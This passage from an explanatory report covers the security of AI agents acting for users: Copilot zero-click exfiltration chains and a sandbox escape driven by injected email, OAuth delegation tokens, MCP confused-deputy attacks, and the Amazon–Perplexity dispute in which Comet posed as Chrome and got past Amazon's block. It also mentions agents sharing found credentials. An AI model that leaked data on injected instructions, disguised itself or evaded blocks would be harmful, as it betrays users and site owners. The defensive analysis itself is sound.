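In the worked example, an agent with no documents or no recipients has no pairs left. An agent that reads no untrusted text still has all 200,000, but a stranger can no longer choose among them. Removing a property can also remove the intended pair. An agent needs all three properties to read a customer's complaint, look up the order and write back, or to read suppliers' invoices, compare them with purchase records and pay them. These are among the most obvious jobs to give an agent, and both rules forbid it to do them unsupervised.

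Meta softens the rule by letting an agent change its properties partway through a run. The agent might search the web first, then lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. That loss has to be permanent because the text from the web stays in the context.

Human approval is the other option, but Meta acknowledges its weaknesses. People may click through a warning without reading it, and a background process may have nobody available to approve its actions. "Trusted" is also a rough category. A trusted colleague can forward a stranger's email along with any instructions in it, and an agent that writes only to trusted suppliers can still send one supplier's prices to another. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and says that following it does not protect an agent from other kinds of failure.

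### More ways out of Copilot

Designers can apply either rule only if they know which properties their agent has. Copilot appeared to come close to complying with both. It read outside mail and private files, but it could not send email, and Microsoft had restricted the links in its answers and the addresses from which its page could load images. It could still communicate through the browser and through a Microsoft service that fetched outside content on request.

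*ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) reports three more zero-click chains in Copilot, found by the same research team, which was by then part of the network-security company Cato Networks. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, one sent data out through Microsoft's search engine, Bing, and another through background services that processed documents Copilot had created. The third escaped from a code-execution sandbox that was supposed to have no access to outside networks. All three could expose anything the victim had permission to access in Microsoft 365, and Microsoft's classifier for malicious instructions stopped none of them.

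Microsoft patched the three flaws between September and November 2026, and Cato knew of no affected customers. Cato sells protection against such attacks, so it benefits if they seem serious. However, Microsoft itself publicly disclosed the sandbox flaw and rated it high severity. The records for the other two were still unpublished in December.

Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes another attack chain, found earlier that year, in which Copilot could leak emails, meeting details and private files after an employee clicked one link. Microsoft's advisory, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), rates the flaw as critical but says that Microsoft had already fixed it and that nobody had exploited it.

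Willison had warned that tools could leak data in almost limitless ways, including by loading an image, and the Copilot cases support his warning. Microsoft closed the known routes in 2025, and researchers found others the next year. A designer who tries to prevent leaks by blocking an agent's external communication has to find every route, including those in software that the agent's team did not write.

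Removing the untrusted text may be more dependable. Reddy and Gujral recommend that an assistant answer from internal sources by default and use outside material only when the user asks. The discoverers contradict each other on whether customers could have excluded outside material. Ravia wrote that, to the team's knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack, but Aim Labs wrote on its page of answers that organisations can configure Copilot to ignore external emails. If that setting was available at the time, turning it on should have kept the malicious email out of the context, but employees would have lost Copilot's help with mail from customers and suppliers.

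### How much the session check limits the loss

Restricting Copilot to its user's permissions limited what an attacker could take, though it did not stop the theft. An email to a junior employee could expose only what that employee could open. If Copilot had used one service account with access to the whole company's files, the same email could have exposed all of them.

The limit applies to each employee separately, so an attacker who writes to everyone in the company gains another person's files with each success. The limit also depends on how carefully the company has set its permissions. Microsoft says that Copilot reaches only data its users may already view, but People Matters' *Microsoft Copilot could expose confidential layoff plans to employees* points out that old sharing settings, public links and oversized groups often let staff view more than anyone intended. Michael Bargury,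 co-founder of the AI-security firm Zenity, told Fortune that companies had counted on friction to discourage curious employees. A person will rarely search thousands of folders for a misfiled restructuring plan, but an agent can do so in answer to an ordinary question.

The harm can also extend beyond the files and messages in Microsoft's software, because a mailbox receives password reset links and login codes for other services. Varonis says SearchLeak could expose such codes, and Willison's example of an attack is an email asking an assistant to forward its user's password resets. Many services accept control of a mailbox as proof of identity, as Instagram's recovery process was supposed to. An attacker who can read an employee's mail through Copilot may therefore be able to take over accounts on systems where Copilot has no permissions. The session check limits the loss to one employee's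 authority, but that authority can be much larger than the permissions Microsoft's software records.

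## Delegation tokens and separate identities for agents

When an agent works inside an employee's login session, the services it calls receive only the employee's identity. If a customer record is deleted, the log shows the employee's name, whether the employee deleted it or the agent did so after reading a stranger's email. An administrator who wants to block the agent has to end the employee's session too.

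The usual remedy is a token that names both the user and the agent. A token is data that a login server issues and a program attaches to its requests in place of a password. Most designs extend OAuth 2.0, the standard that lets one app use a person's account in another.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent research, describes an assistant that prepares a report from approved records and delivers it to one recipient. Suppose an employee named Dora asks a similar agent to summarise the quarter's sales records and mail the summary to Alice, who works for a partner company.

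### OAuth 2.0

Apps that needed someone's mail or contacts used to ask for the password. The app could then do anything its user could, and the user could stop it only by changing the password. OAuth gives the app a limited token instead. For Dora's agent, the most common procedure would go like this:

1. The agent's code sends Dora's browser to the company's authorization server, which checks logins and issues tokens. The request lists scopes, which are short names for kinds of access, such as reading records or sending mail.
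2. Dora logs in and agrees to the scopes. Only the authorization server receives her password.
3. The server sends her browser back to the agent's code with a one-time code.
4. The agent's code trades the one-time code for an access token.
5. It attaches the token to each request. The record store or mail service checks that the token is genuine, current, meant for that service and broad enough for the request.

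The token, like a password, never has to enter the model's context.

*Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a common pattern in which people give an agent their own personal or company credentials instead of delegating access through a token. This brings back the password-sharing problem that OAuth was meant to solve, and a service that receives the password may be unable to tell the agent from its user.

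### Token exchange

An ordinary OAuth token can identify the user and the app that requested it, but it has no standard field for an agent that acts for the user. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, also known as RFC 8693, define such a field and a procedure for trading one token for another:

1. The agent's code starts with Dora's access token and a credential of its own, which proves that it is the report agent.
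2. It sends both to the authorization server. The standard calls Dora's token the subject token and the agent's credential the actor token. The request can also name the service the agent wants to use and the scopes it needs.
3. The server verifies both and decides whether this agent may act for Dora. Her token can help to settle this with a "may_act" field that names the agent.
4. The server issues a new token for the mail service.
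5. The mail service finds both names in the token, applies its rules and can record both in its log.

The new token might contain this:

```json
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "aud": "mail-service",
  "sub": "dora",
  "act": { "sub": "report-agent" },
  "scope": "mail.send",
  "iat": 1796126400,
  "exp": 1796127000
}
```

The "iss" and "aud" fields identify the server that issued the token and the service that should accept it. "sub" names the user and "act" names the agent. The last two fields give the times of issue and expiry in seconds since the start of 1970, here ten minutes apart. The authorization server signs the token, and changing either name would invalidate the signature. This means a stranger's email can't change whose name appears on a request, even if it changes what the agent asks the mail service to do.

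If the authorization server leaves out the "act" line, the result is impersonation, and the mail service can't distinguish the agent's token from one that Dora obtained herself. With the line included, the result is delegation, in which the agent acts for Dora under its own name. RFC 8693 supports both, so a product that follows the standard may still produce logs that don't identify the agent.

Impersonation has the practical advantage of working with older services that don't support the "act" field. A company that wants delegation has to change its services as well as its login server, because a mail service that ignores the field will accept the token and log the message as Dora's.

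### Chains of agents

Suppose the report agent hands its draft to a second agent for review. The review agent makes another exchange, and the new token places one actor inside the other:

```json
{
  "sub": "dora",
  "act": {
    "sub": "review-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "report-agent" }
  }
}
```

The outer "act" claim names the agent making the request, and the inner one names the agent that called it. Without the inner claim, an investigator who found a bad edit could identify the reviewer but not the agent that gave it the job.

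RFC 8693 treats the earlier actors as information only. A service bases its decision on the user and the current actor, and does not check whether the report agent was allowed to bring in a reviewer, so the authorization server has to check that before it issues the token.

The reviewer also needs fewer rights than the report agent, since it only has to read one draft. Passing on fewer rights than one holds, and never more, is called attenuation. Token exchange allows this by letting an agent request fewer scopes, but the server's policy determines whether a request for more succeeds.

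Some systems build attenuation into the token itself. One in Zhou and Zhang's survey, CAPMAS, uses Macaroons, a token format in which any holder can add a restriction but cannot remove one. The issuer has a secret key, *k*, and computes a check value for the token:

*s*₀ = HMAC(*k*, token identifier)

HMAC is a function that mixes a key with a message in such a way that nobody without the key can produce the same result. A holder who adds the restriction *r*₁ ("read only", for example) computes a new value and passes on only that one:

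*s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, *r*₁)

The next holder can add a second restriction in the same way but can't compute *s*₀ from *s*₁, so it can't remove the first. The issuer knows *k*, so it can recompute the sequence and confirm that no restriction has been removed.

This keeps each token from gaining rights, but it does not control what several tokens allow together. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an agent that may buy one item and delegates to two purchasing agents, each of which may also buy one. Both stay within their limits, but the user receives two items. Preventing this requires a shared record of how much of the limit remains. Each agent must reserve its item in that record before buying, and the check and reservation must happen in a single step so that two agents can't both claim the last item.

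A single agent can also exceed the limit if a purchase times out and the agent retries without knowing whether the first attempt succeeded. Shops already use order identifiers to catch such repeats. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may change its plan, split the order or switch to another tool after a timeout, so the second attempt no longer carries the same identifier.

### Stolen tokens and vague scopes

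Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who presents them. In *The First Federal Guidance on AI Agents Is Here*, Kovalsky describes how attackers in August 2025 stole OAuth tokens belonging to Drift, an AI sales chat agent connected to companies' customer databases. With these tokens, the attackers had the same broad access as Drift and took data from more than 700 organisations. Kovalsky works for a security vendor, but the incident also led to a joint advisory from the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency.

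Demonstrating Proof-of-Possession (DPoP) ties a token to a cryptographic key. The agent's code creates a private key and a matching public key, and the authorization server puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token. For each request, the code uses the private key to sign a short statement of the operation, the address and the time. A thief who finds the token in a log file cannot sign this statement without the private key, so a service that checks the signature will refuse the request.

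DPoP does not help if an attacker steers the agent instead of stealing its token. The agent's own code would sign the harmful request with a valid signature. An intruder who controls the computer that holds the private key can also sign requests.

Another extension, Rich Authorization Requests, addresses scopes that are too broad, such as "mail.send", which does not restrict recipients or content. It lets an app describe in structured fields what it wants to do, such as paying a stated amount to a named shop. The authorization server can show these details to the user and put them in the token, but they limit the agent only if the service receiving the token enforces them.

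### Authorization in the Model Context Protocol

Tool servers in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) often call other companies' services in turn. According to *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), MCP authorizes agents mainly through OAuth and follows the draft of OAuth 2.1, which combines OAuth 2.0 with later security advice.

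The June 2025 revision of the MCP specification made authorization optional but set rules for servers that use it over the web. A client must name the tool server it wants a token for, and the server must reject any token issued for another server. The server must not pass the client's token to another service. If a calendar tool needs to call Google, for instance, it has to get a separate token for Google.

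Without the ban on passing tokens through, Google might be unable to tell the agent's software from the tool server, and could record the wrong one in its log. Any limits the tool server was supposed to apply would also be easy to avoid. A dishonest tool server could take a token it received for one purpose and try it elsewhere.

The guidance published with the specification also warns about a confused deputy. It concerns a tool server that connects many agents to an outside service but has only one OAuth identity there:

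1. A user approves the tool server's access to the outside service, which stores a cookie in the user's browser to remember the approval.
2. An attacker registers a client of their own with the tool server, giving a return address that the attacker controls.
3. The attacker gets the user to click a link that starts a new authorization through the tool server.
4. The outside service recognises the tool server and the cookie, so it skips the consent screen.
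5. The tool server sends the resulting authorization code to the attacker's address, and the attacker can trade it for access to the user's account.

The attack involves no language model. The user had approved the tool server but not the attacker's client. The guidance requires the tool server to ask for the user's consent separately for each client before contacting the outside service.

These rules control which token reaches which server. Zhou and Zhang describe the scopes in MCP and the Agent-to-Agent protocol as coarse. A tool server can follow all of these rules and still accept a token that lets the agent email anything to anyone.

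### Proposals for agents

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., January 2025) proposes three linked tokens. One identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and the third, a delegation token, records that the user has authorized the agent within stated limits. A user could describe the limits in ordinary language, but a service can't reliably enforce such a description, so software would turn it into structured permissions that someone can inspect.

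The OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard built on OAuth, followed with a white paper on 7 October 2025. The Foundation preferred explicit delegation to impersonation and considered existing standards adequate for agents within one organisation. It saw more problems where agents work across organisations, run unsupervised for long periods or delegate to other agents. Replying later to NIST's request for comments, the group behind the paper said that agent systems expect more detailed answers from identity software than the software companies have installed can give (OpenID Foundation, 2026).

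In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) points out that existing specifications do not define one consistent way to use "act" across several common kinds of token. McGuinness adds in a blog post that services guess instead, for instance from the name of the app that requested the token. Guessing may work inside one company's product, but another company's service has no reason to guess the same way.

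His proposal is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, so it has no official standing. Its first version was set to expire on 1 November 2026. In August 2026, NIST still described two related efforts as emerging. One is a way to identify programs that run across several systems, and the other is a way for an agent to use a login at one service to get a token for another. NIST also mentioned Transaction Tokens, a specification for passing the details of an authorization through a chain of people and agents.

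### Why agents might need identities of their own

In February 2026, Booth and colleagues proposed a NIST project in a paper that consists largely of questions. They ask how a system should tell agents from people, how to link an agent to the user it acts for, and how to apply least privilege to a program whose actions are hard to predict. They leave agents from untrusted outside sources for later. They also exclude retrieval-augmented generation, the search-then-answer method Copilot used when EchoLeak was discovered. The project's first stage therefore does not cover EchoLeak, one of the best-documented attacks on an assistant with its user's permissions.

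By August, NIST had taken a firmer position, calling in a blog post for companies to treat agents as "first-class entities" with their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, bound to the identity of the user or system that operates them. NIST criticised the common practice of running an agent on an employee's computer under the employee's local account, because the company then can't prove whether the employee or the agent gave a command.

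Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, set out NIST's principles with three co-authors on 27 October. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them, and these parts bear on delegation:

- An agent has an accountable identity of its own, distinct from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it.
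- Its access is minimal, temporary and revocable.
- The rules for what it may do are separate from its decisions about what to try.
- A tamper-evident record, which the agent can't alter, shows what it did.

According to Biometric Update, preventing a confused deputy requires combining four of the principles: delegation, least privilege, separate policy and deterministic access decisions (the same facts always produce the same answer). Hardy's example supports this, because recording the customer's name beside the compiler's would have helped Tymshare find the culprit but would not have saved the billing records. NIST accepts that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle.

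Another reason to give an agent its own identity is that, if it starts to misbehave, an administrator can revoke its credentials everywhere without locking out the people it works for. But Zhou and Zhang note that revocation does not recall information already delivered or, by itself, stop a request that another service has already accepted.

Separate identities also create some work. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* reports that a study group at the Kantara Initiative, an identity-standards organisation, found that agents can exist for seconds and that anyone can copy them in large numbers. Companies may forget to delete an agent's identity when they retire the agent, or give it new abilities without reviewing its access. A credential that is easy to copy is also weak evidence of which agent is using it. During the attack on the AI-hosting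 company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI's agents found working credentials and shared them with one another.

An agent's identity belongs to a running program with a particular job, not to the language model inside it. Zhou and Zhang observe that two tasks that share a model can have different identities and permissions. If the same model served Dora's report agent and a payroll assistant, a permission attached to the model would apply to both.

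### Combining the user's, the agent's and the task's rights

There is good evidence for limiting an agent to its user's permissions. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* reports that its security testers found several agents that held individual employees' credentials but answered any authorized user of the internal network, so anyone who could reach such an agent could misuse a colleague's access. NVIDIA recommends matching an agent's permissions to those of whoever is using it. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026) describes the same rule in guidance from Amazon's cloud division and the SANS Institute, a security-training organisation.

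That rule does not conflict with giving the agent an identity. The trouble starts if the agent's identity carries extra permissions that its user lacks. A system can avoid this by allowing an action only if the user's permissions, the agent's permissions and the task all allow it. In set notation, with *U*, *A* and *T* for the three sets of rights, the agent's effective rights are

*R* = *U* ∩ *A* ∩ *T*

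For her report, Dora has asked the agent to include a finance forecast and to post the summary on the company's public website as well as mail it to Alice. The result might look like this:

| Action | Dora may | Agent may | Part of the task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the sales records | yes | yes | yes | allowed |
| Read the finance forecast | no | yes | yes | refused |
| Post the summary on the website | yes | no | yes | refused |
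| Mail the summary to Bob | yes | yes | no | refused |
| Mail the summary to Alice | yes | yes | yes | allowed |

The agent may read the finance forecast because it also works for the finance team, so a service account with the agent's rights would have opened it for Dora. Under the session-only rule, the agent could have posted on the website, although the company doesn't let agents publish anything. Only the task column blocks the message to Bob. An instruction in a sales record to copy Bob would therefore have no effect, as long as the model cannot change the list of what the task includes.

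Adding a column can only remove rights, so it keeps all the protection of the session-only view. The agent's column also gives a company one place to forbid all agents from publishing, whoever they work for. A token with "sub" and "act" supplies only two of the names. The authorization server or the mail service still has to look up the rights that go with each, find out what the task allows, and calculate the intersection.

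### Agents with no human session

The intersection is harder to apply to an agent that runs when nobody is logged in. In *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, Bradshaw (2026) imagines a procurement agent that reads email and places orders unattended. To save time, its developers reuse an existing service account with broad rights. Two weeks later, auditors find that the agent has placed orders outside company policy, renewed contracts at old prices and changed suppliers' bank details. An ordinary service account would permit each of these actions.

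An employee can authorize an agent in advance. OAuth refresh tokens, for example, let a program get new access tokens after the employee has logged out. The agent's access still depends on the employee's permissions, and the log can still name both of them. But if the employee changes jobs, the agent may lose access it needs or gain access it shouldn't have. An employee who approved a weekly order months ago also won't be there to notice if this week's order is unusual.

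A company could instead let the agent act in its own name. The token's "sub" field would then name the agent, and there would be no separate user. Bradshaw wants each such agent to have a named sponsor and a bounded mandate. The sponsor gives auditors someone to question, but naming a sponsor does not limit what the agent can do, so the mandate must.

The company itself is the delegator for an agent of this kind, and it can list what it permits for each job. That list can replace the user's column, so the intersection still has three parts. The list for a procurement job might allow orders from approved suppliers up to a fixed sum and exclude changes to bank details. If the company relies on the agent's account alone, any supplier who sends an email could get the agent to use permissions the supplier lacks, as Tymshare's customers could with the compiler.

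The session argument therefore needs a limited exception for scheduled agents. They need an identity that does not depend on a live login, and someone has to grant them permissions in advance. This exception doesn't justify letting an agent use those permissions when a logged-in user makes a request, since that user's rights can then limit what the agent does.

### What a valid token can leave out

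A system can have both names in its tokens and the right three lists of permissions, and still lose part of what the user approved. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a user permits an agent to send one summary to Alice. The system correctly records the content and the recipient, but then issues a credential that grants a general permission to send mail.

Dora's token above has this defect. Its scope is "mail.send", and it doesn't mention Alice or the summary. If the agent tries to mail the summary to Bob, the token will pass the mail service's checks, because its signature is valid, it hasn't expired and its scope covers sending mail. The service will have worked correctly, and checking the token more carefully wouldn't help, because the token doesn't contain the restriction.

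Zhou and Zhang express the requirement as a relation between two sets, once the system has described both in the same terms:

effects the controls allow ⊆ effects the approved policy allows

Here the policy allows only one effect, the summary reaching Alice. The token allows any message to reach anyone, which is more than the policy allows. A system may not be more permissive than the policy, but it may be stricter, although this prevents some useful work.

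A detailed authorization request could carry the missing restrictions:

```json
{
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "send_message",
    "recipient": "alice",
    "document": "summary-7"
  }]
}
```

The mail service would have to interpret these fields and check each message against them. If it can't, the company can put a program that does this between the agent and the mail service, as long as the agent has no other route to the service.

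The system can easily check the recipient if a trustworthy directory supplies Alice's address. The content is harder to check because the summary doesn't exist yet when Dora grants the permission. She could approve the finished text, and the checking program could then block any message that differs from it. Otherwise the agent decides what counts as the summary, and a passage in one of the sales records could lead it to include the customers' bank details in a message to Alice.

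## Amazon's suit against Perplexity and the law of agency

An employer that runs its own mail service can decide which agents may send mail. On a public shopping site, the customer chooses the agent, but someone else owns the servers. Amazon and Perplexity have been in court since November 2025 over whether a customer may let an agent use their login when the site's owner objects.

### Comet in the Amazon store

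Perplexity's web browser, Comet, runs on the user's own computer and includes an optional agent called the Assistant. When a user asks for an item on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and gets back instructions for navigating the site, according to the appeals court's description quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). Perplexity's servers therefore direct the shopping, but the user's browser sends the requests to Amazon.

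Amazon's lawyer set out the company's complaints in a letter on 31 October 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025). According to the letter, Perplexity had placed customers' orders in 2024 through a few Amazon accounts that it managed itself, and had agreed to stop. In August 2025, Amazon found the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser in its store, presenting itself as Google's Chrome browser. Perplexity refused to identify the agent, so Amazon blocked it, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got past the block. Kaba also complained that Comet might not choose the best price or delivery method, and that prompt injection could make it act against Amazon's customers.

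Perplexity answered that the agent stands in for the user. In a blog post that Sneos (2025) reproduces, the company claimed that the Assistant visits a website with the user's credentials, permissions and rights, and can do only what the user can. It added that an assistant must be indistinguishable from its user, because companies have no right to discriminate between people based on the AI they choose.

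Amazon, like Perplexity, has money at stake, because it sells advertising that an agent doesn't look at. JD Supra's *Amazon Claims It’s a Victim of AI Lockpicking* notes that Perplexity also accused Amazon of protecting its own AI plans.

### Facebook v. Power Ventures

Kaba relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. Power Ventures ran a website that gathered a person's contacts from several social networks. In 2008 it used members' Facebook accounts, with their permission, to send promotional messages to their friends. Facebook told the company in writing to stop and blocked its IP address, but Power Ventures switched to other addresses.

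The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, forbids people to access a computer without authorization. The court held that Power Ventures broke this law because it kept accessing Facebook's computers after Facebook's letter, even though the members had agreed. It compared the company to a man who wants to borrow jewellery from a friend's safe deposit box. The friend gives him the key, but the bank throws him out because he arrives with a shotgun. He needs both the friend's permission to open the box and the bank's permission to enter the building.

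District Judge Maxine Chesney applied this precedent to Comet on 9 March 2026. No court had used it against an AI agent before, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). Chesney found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon" (quoted in Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*). She issued a preliminary injunction that would have kept Perplexity out of password-protected parts of Amazon's site while the case continued. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported that the Ninth Circuit put the order on hold eight days later.

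### Who entered Amazon's computers

On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction. The judges did not decide whether Amazon's refusal overrode the customer's consent. They asked who had accessed Amazon's computers in the first place, and concluded that the customer had. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) summarises their reasons:

- The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorization, which means a person. The Assistant is a tool, so it can't "access" anything in the statute's sense.
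- To access a computer is to enter it. Perplexity received screenshots and sent instructions, but neither activity amounts to entering Amazon's servers.
- The CFAA is a criminal law as well as a civil one, and courts resolve genuine ambiguity in such laws against liability. On Amazon's reading, customers could face prosecution for helping Perplexity get in.

The judges reached the same result under California's version of the law. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026), they read *Power Ventures* as a decision mainly about authorization, in which the court had assumed without much analysis that the company itself had accessed Facebook's servers.

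In the bank analogy, the 2026 decision corresponds to the friend entering the bank herself with an adviser on the telephone. At the hearing, Judge Eric Tung had tried a different version, in which the user gives Perplexity the key and Perplexity goes in. He remarked that much of the case "turns on the proper analogy", according to Stockopedia.

The court's distinction depends on whose machine sends the requests, which matters little for security. If Perplexity moved the browser to its own data centre, an attacker who could steer the agent's choices could still make it do the same things to a customer's account. Ropes & Gray warn, however, that the legal result might change.

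The decision is also narrow. The judges said they were not creating a new legal regime for agents, and a footnote said Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and added comments to McCarthy's post, expects courts to examine how much a supplier does for its users. He thinks the supplier would become the one who acts past some undefined point.

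Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the appeal, but on 10 September the court left its ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint. According to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026), Amazon relies on contract law in the new complaint and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted.

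In the most recent ruling, at the start of December, a federal judge narrowed the amended complaint but let Amazon pursue its claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). If the assistant on those devices contacts Amazon from Perplexity's servers, the reasoning in the August ruling would not protect it.

### The resource owner's consent

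Neither court has held that a customer can hand over a session against the website owner's wishes. Judge Chesney thought the owner's refusal was decisive, and the Ninth Circuit found that the customer had not handed anything over under the CFAA.

In terms of Lampson's access matrix, Amazon in effect claims that its customers' permissions lack the copy flag that would let customers pass them on. The system checks that flag only when someone asks it to create a separate row of permissions for the agent. An agent inside the customer's session uses the customer's row, so the system never checks the flag.

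The owner's consent can be added to the intersection that limited Dora's report agent. If *O* is the set of actions that the resource's owner allows this agent to perform, the agent's effective rights become

*R* = *U* ∩ *O* ∩ *A* ∩ *T*

Dora's employer owned the mail service and also set the rules for its agents, so *O* needed no separate mention. On Amazon's site, *O* might include looking at products but not placing orders. If Amazon refuses all agents, *O* and *R* are both empty, whatever the customer has agreed to.

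Amazon can apply such a rule only to agents it can recognise. Websites usually identify software by its user-agent string, which the software itself supplies, and Comet used Chrome's. A token that names both the user and the agent would be much better evidence, because the agent can't alter it. But a missing token would prove little, since a person using an ordinary browser doesn't have one either.

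Amazon faced the same difficulty with Meta's shopping agent, Muse, in September 2026. Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* reports that Amazon used its robots.txt, a public file used to ask automated visitors to stay away, to disallow 99 named agents from the whole site. Muse was not listed because it had no published name, and robots.txt can't enforce its restrictions. Amazon still detected Muse and showed Muse's users a notice that an unauthorized agent violated the Conditions of Use.

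Those conditions bind the shopper, who accepted them on opening an account, and not Meta, so enforcing them means acting against one's own customers. Amazon suspended the accounts of Comet users and then changed its mind, according to IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*. A contract claim can still be valuable where the other side has accepted the terms. Ropes & Gray note that LinkedIn lost an appeal over the CFAA in its dispute with the data-scraping company hiQ, but ended the dispute with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction.

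Perplexity has some reason to object to identifying its agent. If agents identify themselves, Amazon can turn away one with a known security hole, but it can also turn away a competitor's agent that finds lower prices elsewhere. Access control can enforce either decision, and whether a dominant shop should be free to exclude competitors' agents is a matter for competition law. This doesn't justify disguising an agent, because a shop that can't tell agents from people can't set a lower spending limit for agents, or shut out one that attackers have taken over, without doing the same to its human customers.

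### Actual and apparent authority

Agency law has long governed relations between delegators, the people who act for them, and the outsiders those people deal with. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (American Law Institute, 2006), an influential summary of US law, describes two kinds of authority that let a human agent legally bind a principal (the delegator).

A human agent has actual authority to do what they reasonably believe the legal principal wants, based on what the legal principal has told or shown them. The agent has apparent authority if an outsider reasonably believes that the agent may act for the legal principal, and that belief traces back to something the legal principal said or did.

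Suppose a firm privately tells its buyer to spend no more than $1,000 on any order, then introduces her to its suppliers. She orders $5,000 worth of paper from a supplier who doesn't know about the limit. She had no actual authority to do so, but the firm will probably have to pay because it presented her as an ordinary buyer. It can then try to recover the money from her.

Dora had approved one summary, but her token allowed any mail, which left the same gap. The law would settle afterwards who bears the loss. A computer system can close the gap in advance if the service receives the limit and checks it.

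The requirement that the belief trace back to the legal principal is also useful because it means that a swindler who claims to speak for the firm gains no authority by sounding convincing. A language model does not reliably follow any comparable rule when it reads a stranger's email.

Agency law does not oblige an outsider to deal with a human agent. A supplier can generally decline an order from a firm's buyer and insist on hearing from the firm directly, so agency law gives Perplexity little help against Amazon's refusal.

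### Programs as instruments, and Moffatt v. Air Canada

The *Restatement* does not count a computer program as a legal agent. Agency is a relationship between persons, in which the agent agrees to act for the legal principal and owes them loyalty. A program is an instrument of whoever uses it, and that person bears the legal consequences even when it malfunctions in a way nobody foresaw. The drafters wrote this long before language models and limited it to the programs of their time. The Ninth Circuit's description of the Assistant as a tool is consistent with this view, but the judges were interpreting the CFAA, not the law of agency.

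The difference can matter to a user because an employer can sometimes escape liability for an employee who abandons the job to pursue their own purpose, while a person whose instrument goes wrong cannot make that argument. Under the instrument view, if text in a product review led a shopping agent to order ten televisions, the order would at first count as the user's, and the user would have to seek a refund from the shop or damages from the agent's supplier.

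*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) applied similar reasoning to a chatbot's statements. Jake Moffatt needed to fly after his grandmother's death, and the airline's chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The chatbot linked to another page of the website, where the airline said it did not give the discount after travel. Air Canada refused the claim and argued it was not liable for what the chatbot had said.

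British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, took Air Canada to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the idea. The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline had to take reasonable care that its information was accurate. A customer had no reason to know that one part of the site was more reliable than another. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

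The decision does not bind other courts and did not rest on apparent authority, but it shows a limit of checking tool calls. A chatbot with no permissions in the refund system can still make its company owe a refund, because a customer may reasonably rely on what it writes. To control this risk, a company also has to check the chatbot's answers, for instance by having ordinary code supply the wording of its fare rules.

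### Hidden action and monitoring

Economists study delegation as a problem of conflicting interests. Jensen and Meckling's *Theory of the Firm* (1976) describes a delegator who hires another person and gives them some power to make decisions. If both look after their own interests, the person hired will not always do what is best for the delegator. The costs include the delegator's spending on monitoring, the hired person's spending on guarantees of good conduct, and the loss that remains despite both.

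The usual source of trouble is hidden action, in which the delegator sees the result but not the work. Suppose someone pays a shopper to find a good coat. Careful shopping costs the shopper $20 worth of effort and succeeds 90% of the time, while careless shopping costs nothing and succeeds 60% of the time. A bonus *b* for success makes care worthwhile if

0.9*b* − 20 ≥ 0.6*b*

so the bonus has to be at least $66.67. Monitoring offers another way. If the delegator catches carelessness with probability *m* and then deducts a penalty *f*, care pays when *mf* ≥ 20. With a penalty of $100, checking one job in five is enough.

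The problem of hidden action also applies to language-model agents. Someone who sends Comet to buy a coat sees the coat and the price, but may never learn about the cheaper coat it passed over or the web page that influenced its choice. Principals can still monitor these agents, and in some respects more easily, because code can record every tool call with little effort.

Bonuses and penalties do not work on a language model the way they work on a human agent. The model has no use for $66.67 and loses nothing if someone deducts it. It has no career to protect, and nobody can sue it. Developers reward models during training, which makes some behaviour more likely later, but a user who sends an agent shopping is not training it and can't change its rewards for that purchase.

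Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) uses economics and agency law to analyse AI agents. Kolt finds that they raise the old problems of unequal information, discretion and loyalty, but doubts that the standard remedies will work on systems that make decisions nobody can interpret, at great speed and scale. He calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents visible and assign liability for what they do.

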